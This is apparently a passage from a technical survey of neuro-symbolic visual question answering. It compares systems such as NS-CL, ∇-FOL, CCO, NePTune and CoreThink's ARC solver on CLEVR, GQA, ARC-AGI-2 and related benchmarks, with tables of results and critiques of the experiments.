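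Uselis and colleagues tested DINO and CLIP, two widely used networks pretrained on very large image collections, and found that both handled new combinations better than chance but far from perfectly. They also proved that a network can generalise perfectly from a few combinations if it represents each concept as a separate part and adds the parts together. DINO and CLIP seem to have learned this structure only partially.

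## Photographs and general-purpose vision-language models

CLEVR's questions use 19 concepts, and its objects stand on a plain background. Photographs show thousands of kinds of objects, often partly hidden, and people ask about them in their own words.

Mao and colleagues tested NS-CL on photographs from VQS, a dataset of questions for which people had marked the relevant image regions. Each model chose among 18 possible answers. NS-CL did about as well as MAC and a much simpler baseline, a small network that scores each candidate answer using image features and the question's words without their order. A model that ignores word order can't distinguish "the dog left of the man" from "the man left of the dog". Its similar performance to NS-CL means that either few of these questions depend on word order, or errors elsewhere in NS-CL cancel out the benefit of having programs.

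On VQS, NS-CL also relied on a pretrained grammar tool to turn questions into programs, which it had learned to do itself on CLEVR. The result therefore doesn't show whether NS-CL could learn to parse people's questions from answers alone.

### Perfect descriptions and real ones

Super-CLEVR's models also ran on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Each question is generated from a template and comes with a correct program, and most of the photographs have a *scene graph*, a hand-checked list of the objects, their attributes and their relations. Researchers can therefore diagnose errors more precisely by replacing the output of either the parser or the perception module with the right answer and seeing what improves.

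Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, did this with a system called ∇-FOL, short for differentiable first-order logic. Like NS-CL, it combines concept scores by fixed rules, but it treats the scores as independent probabilities. `Filter` multiplies them, as in P-NSVQA, and "exists" and "for all" have these formulas:

`Exists: 1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)`

`For all: Π_i p_i`

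If two objects each have a 0.5 probability of being a dog, ∇-FOL gives "Is there a dog?" a probability of 0.75, whereas NS-CL's `Exist` would return 0.5.

With the scene graphs and the correct programs, ∇-FOL answered 96% of questions correctly, and nearly all its errors came from mistakes in the annotations. With features from a standard object detector instead of the scene graphs, it answered 51.9% correctly, though on a different set of test questions. Replacing the correct programs with those of a trained parser lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points. So fixed logic works on questions about photographs too, but the descriptions it gets from perception are poor.

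Amizadeh and colleagues then used ∇-FOL to sort the questions. A question is "easy" if logic gets it right from the detector's features and the correct program, and "hard" if it doesn't. They proposed a model's accuracy on the hard questions as a measure of reasoning, because the model has to make up for what perception missed:

| Model | All questions | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇-FOL, own parser | 51.5% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
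| ∇-FOL with calibration | 54.8% | 12.9% | 93.7% |
| MAC | 55.4% | 30.5% | 76.3% |
| LXMERT | 61.1% | 38.4% | 82.1% |

The first row follows almost entirely from how the sets are defined. The rows for MAC and the pretrained model LXMERT are more informative. Both models correctly answer about a third of the questions that logic cannot answer from the same features, and they get around a fifth of the questions it can answer wrong.

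The first ability hardly seems to count as reasoning. A model that has seen many wooden chairs can guess that a blurry chair is wooden. Such guesses raise accuracy on ordinary photographs but would mislead a model when the combination of object and material is unusual, which is the case that matters for systematic generalisation.

Calibration gives ∇-FOL a little of the same ability. A network processes the concepts in the program and sets four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which adjust each score *p*:

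`C(p) = c · p^a / ( c · p^a + d · (1 − c) · (1 − p)^b )`

With *a* = *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the scores don't change. If *c* rises to 0.8, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.63, while a score of 0.01 becomes only 0.04. The context of the question can therefore reverse an uncertain judgement but has little effect on a confident one. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall, but errors increased on questions that plain logic had answered correctly.

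### Why NS-CL's accuracy halves on photographs

In *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021), Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rebuilt NS-CL for GQA with as few changes as possible. Even with correct programs, it scored 47.0%, compared with 98.9% on CLEVR. They attribute the gap to two differences between the datasets.

Concepts in photographs vary widely in frequency, from common ones like "window" to rare ones like "eraser", whereas CLEVR uses all its concepts about equally often. NS-CL compares only the directions of vectors, so a concept vector can't represent how common the concept is. A newer system, CCO, also learns a length for each concept vector. Common concepts ended up with longer vectors, and so with higher scores.

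The other difference is that some steps matter more than others. In "What is the little boy doing?", the word "boy" is usually enough to find the right person. CCO uses the whole program to predict a weight for each step, then adds up the weighted scores.

| Concept vectors | Steps | Accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | Equal weights | 47.0% |
| Direction only | Learned weights | 51.3% |
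| Unrestricted length | Learned weights | 54.7% |
| Learned length for each type of step | Learned weights | 56.1% |

Part of this improvement may come from fixing a problem that the rebuilding introduced. NS-CL combines conditions by taking the minimum score, but Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took the average because it made training more stable. Their main example of a failure is "Is there a bag in this image that is not black?", where a high score for "bag" outweighed a low score for "not black" and the model wrongly answered "yes". If the black bag scored 0.9 for "bag" and 0.1 for "not black" (invented values), the average would be 0.5, but the minimum would be 0.1, which would rule the bag out. The example is therefore much stronger evidence against averaging than against NS-CL's own rule.

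Their results with correct inputs agree with those of Amizadeh and colleagues. CCO scored 89.6% when given the true scene graphs, about the same as people (89.3%). The parser hardly matters on GQA, although it was the weak point on CLOSURE. A better parser raised the share of exactly correct programs from 85.1% to 91.2%, but accuracy rose only from 54.0% to 54.1%.

On GQA's official test, CCO reached 56.4%, behind LXMERT at 60.3% and the best neural model in the comparison at 63.2%. This test is a poor measure of an executor's strengths, because it doesn't single out new combinations and rarely needs several steps of reasoning. Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed every `Filter` and `Relate` step that a program could do without, which changed 59% of the questions but lowered CCO's accuracy by only 2.6 points.

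LXMERT lost more accuracy than CCO when the extra description was removed. Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues take this as a sign that neural models make better use of adjectives and relations. Super-CLEVR reports that MDETR lost accuracy in a similar test on GQA, and interprets the loss as a lack of robustness. Both interpretations have some merit. If perception is unreliable, "in front of the table" is useful evidence about which person is the boy, and a model that uses it will be less accurate without it.

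### Language models that write the program

NS-CL, LEFT and NeSyCoCo all have to learn their concepts from training data for each new domain. VisProg and ViperGPT, two systems from 2023, avoid this because their programs call pretrained vision models. VisProg's programs use a fixed set of modules, while ViperGPT writes Python. For the report's opening question, a simplified program might be:

`anchor = find("red matte object")[0]`

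`cubes = [c for c in find("cube") if c.x > anchor.x]`

`return ask(cubes[0], "What colour is this?")`

This needs no training and isn't limited to a small DSL, but every step is an all-or-nothing decision. If `find` misses the cube, the list is empty and the program crashes. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, traced many of ViperGPT's failures to choosing an object by its place in a list, as `[0]` does here.

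In their tests, ViperGPT scored 36.1% on CLEVR and 31.1% on the human-written questions of CLEVR-Humans. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open vision-language model, scored 90.3% and 86.0% without writing any program. Within about two years, models built by ordinary pretraining had overtaken the 2023 systems.

NePTune itself keeps the Python programs but makes the decisions soft. A detector, Grounding DINO, draws boxes around the objects that the question mentions. The program then puts simple questions to a vision-language model about each box, such as "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?", and turns the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability:

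`s = e^yes / ( e^yes + e^no )`

NePTune then combines the scores much as NS-CL does, but its programs can also use Python's loops and conditions. No part of NePTune needs training, but it can be trained because its operations are soft.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi compared three vision-language models answering alone with the same models inside NePTune. In each cell, the first figure is for the model alone:

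| Test | InternVL2.5-8B | Ovis1.6-9B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 90.3% → 92.7% | 85.0% → 88.8% | 93.6% → 82.6% |
| Multi-step puzzles (CLEVR scenes) | 52% → 60% | 47% → 57% | 43% → 53% |
| Abstract patterns (CLEVR scenes) | 47% → 80% | 49% → 80% | 53% → 71% |
| Finding a described object (CLEVR scenes) | 27% → 91% | 4% → 75% | 21% → 71% |
| The same, in photographs | 76.1% → 78.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 81.1% → 80.9% |
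| The same, in video-game images | 7.0% → 69.7% | 2.8% → 56.3% | 1.8% → 68.9% |

The largest gains are on finding objects in CLEVR scenes and game images, and the detector, Grounding DINO, may account for much of them. NePTune chooses among boxes the detector has already drawn, while a model working alone presumably has to produce the location itself. Florence-2, a neural model built for tasks like this, scored 58.7% on the game images by itself. NePTune with InternVL beats that score by 11 points, compared with a 63-point lead over InternVL alone.

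The gain on photographs is small. With InternVL, it also depends on a final verification step. Without that step, NePTune scored 71.6%, lower than InternVL alone. The gains on abstract patterns are harder to explain by better detection, and are probably the best evidence here that explicit programs help.

Splitting a question into parts can lower accuracy, as it did for Qwen2-VL, which lost 11 points on CLEVR. On simple questions about single concepts in CLEVR scenes, it scored 86.6 out of 100, compared with 94.5 for InternVL. Errors accumulate when a program needs several such answers. Qwen2-VL evidently answers whole questions more reliably than its accuracy on single concepts would suggest.

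The program's effect also depends on the type of question. With InternVL, it raised accuracy on counting questions from 74.6% to 87.1% but lowered accuracy on questions that compare attributes from 98.6% to 91.9%, because the model is poor at judging whether two marked objects share an attribute such as size.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi also built NePTune up in stages on CLEVR-Humans. A version with concepts learned from CLEVR and purely logical programs scored 56.1%. Taking the concept scores from InternVL raised this to 68.5%, and adding Python's loops and conditions raised it to 87.7%. Much of the older systems' trouble with human-written questions therefore came from the restricted language of their programs. The complete system still scores less than two points above InternVL alone.

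NePTune also uses far more computation than the models it is compared with. Each concept takes one question per object, and each relation takes one per pair of objects. For the opening question in a scene with ten objects, "red", "matte" and "cube" would take 30 questions and "right of" another 100, while the model alone answers once. Some of the gain could come from the number of questions. All three models are also small and date from around 2024, so these gaps are a poor guide to what a program would add to today's leading models.

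### Describing the image first

A vision-language model can imitate the separation of perception from reasoning without a program if it first describes the image in words and then reasons from the description. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* on three kinds of abstract puzzle that require inferring a rule from a few example images. The model described each image without seeing the others, so the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule.

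| Puzzle | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (transforming coloured grids) | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO (sorting line drawings) | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE (which objects light the machine) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

Wang, Huang and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. Better perception would probably fix a smaller share, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Perception comes first, so when a model misread the image and would also have missed the rule, they counted only a perception failure.

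They credit the gains entirely to better perception, but a model that writes descriptions also does more computation before it answers. The second stage also still received the images, so these results don't show how well a model reasons from text alone.

Another experiment is more convincing. When GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% that GPT-4o scored by itself. In a sample of 50 of these puzzles, all nine remaining errors were in the reasoning. LLaVA-1.5 could already do most of this reasoning, but its perception was too poor for it to reason correctly from the images.

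Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, did take the image away. They gave five models problems in physics and geometry with the original diagram, with the model's own description in its place, or with a description that a person had written:

| Model | Physics: diagram | Own description | Human description | Geometry: diagram | Own description | Human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
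| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0% | 55.9% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 39.2% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 35.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26.2% | 25.5% | 28.7% | 30.3% | 28.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 27.0% | 26.2% | 28.7% | 30.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.2% | 32.8% | 28.4% | 52.2% |

Describing the diagram first helped only Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other four models mostly lost a few points, presumably because their descriptions left out or distorted details they could have used when answering directly from the diagram.

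To estimate how many errors come from perception, Jaiswal and colleagues took the problems that each model had failed with the diagram and counted how many it solved with the human description. In geometry, the models solved between 33% and 58% of these problems. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61%, but the others solved only 7% to 19%, apparently because they couldn't do the physics even with the description. The share of errors that come from perception therefore depends on both the model and the subject.

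These shares are rough, partly because a model may solve some failed problems on a second attempt whatever it receives. The models' descriptions also had to cover the diagram's "governing principles", not just its contents. If the human-written descriptions did the same, they may have identified which law to apply, which is part of the reasoning.

### Why training favours reasoning

Vision-language models usually go through post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to solve problems step by step. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* that this improves reasoning much more than perception. They trained two models, each with two billion parameters, on pictures of Sudoku puzzles and graph-colouring problems. The models had to write out what the picture showed, then solve the problem. To measure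 reasoning separately, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's transcription with the correct one.

When the models learned from worked solutions, reasoning accuracy rose by 44 to 68 points and perception accuracy by far less. The transcription made up only about 2% of the text in each solution, so the usual loss, which averages over all the words, almost ignored it. Wu and colleagues instead averaged the two parts separately and weighted them:

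`loss = λ · (loss on transcription / its length) + (1 − λ) · (loss on reasoning / its length)`

A version that sets the weight automatically during training raised one model's graph-colouring accuracy from 9.8% to 25.0% and the other model's Sudoku accuracy from 0.8% to 19.0%.

Reinforcement learning has a different problem, which NS-CL shares. The reward depends on the final answer, so a perfect transcription gets no reward if the reasoning then goes wrong. Across the models' attempts, the reward correlated at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception and at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning. Adding a reward for correct perception raised accuracy by up to six points. The problem is less severe for NS-CL because its executor makes no mistakes that training has to correct, and because its curriculum begins with questions that depend almost entirely on perception.

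The benefits were much smaller on realistic images, at most 3.3 points from reweighting and 1.3 from the extra reward. It is uncertain whether the same imbalance limits much larger models, but short descriptions and rewards for answers, which cause it, are not specific to small models.

### Added structure or added computation?

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) contains a few pairs of coloured grids. A solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell counts as failure. ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor, has puzzles that combine several rules in new ways, so it tests something close to systematic generalisation.

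Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, describe a system from their company, CoreThink AI, that adds explicit objects to a language model. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code treats the most common colour as background and groups touching cells of other colours into objects.
2. A language model proposes rules from a list of 22 hand-written patterns, such as filling every enclosed hole.
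3. The system keeps the proposals that recur across the example pairs.
4. Another language model, Grok-4, receives these as hints and usually draws the final grid itself.

Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% on the public puzzles, and the complete system scored 24.4%, a difference of about ten out of 120 puzzles. In most cases no fixed code carries out the rule, so the result supports using explicit objects and a restricted list of rules more than it supports symbolic execution.

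Das and colleagues also tested the hints and repeated attempts separately:

| | One attempt | Several attempts, with a vote on each cell |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Hints | 20.5% | 24.4% |

Repeated attempts added two to four points and hints added five to seven, so more attempts alone don't explain the improvement. But the hints also take computation. One model searches each example for patterns five times, and a second helps describe ambiguous objects. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't equalise the computation. A better control would use the same number of calls to generate unstructured advice.

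Their own comparison includes a system close to that, ARC Lang Solver, which has no object descriptions or list of patterns. It uses a language model to write instructions in plain English, test them on the example pairs and revise them. It scored 26.6% in the same evaluation, slightly more than the system with explicit objects. Choosing between the two systems' answers raised the score to 30.8%, so they solve partly different puzzles.

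Das and colleagues then adapted their method to KiVA, a set of visual analogies. The score rose from 30.7% to 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 35.1% to 42.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 76.0% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ARC-AGI-2 scores date from November 2025, when GPT-5-Pro scored 18.3% by itself. Das and colleagues note that later systems have scored higher than theirs.

A purely neural model has also done well on the original ARC puzzles. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each puzzle as turning one image into another. They trained an ordinary vision Transformer from scratch on ARC data alone, then trained it further on each new puzzle's examples before it answered. It scored 60.4%, close to the average human score, without any language, list of objects or hand-written rules. These puzzles are easier than those of ARC-AGI-2, so the score isn't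 comparable with 24.4%, but it shows that extra computation on a new problem can also help a network with no symbolic part.
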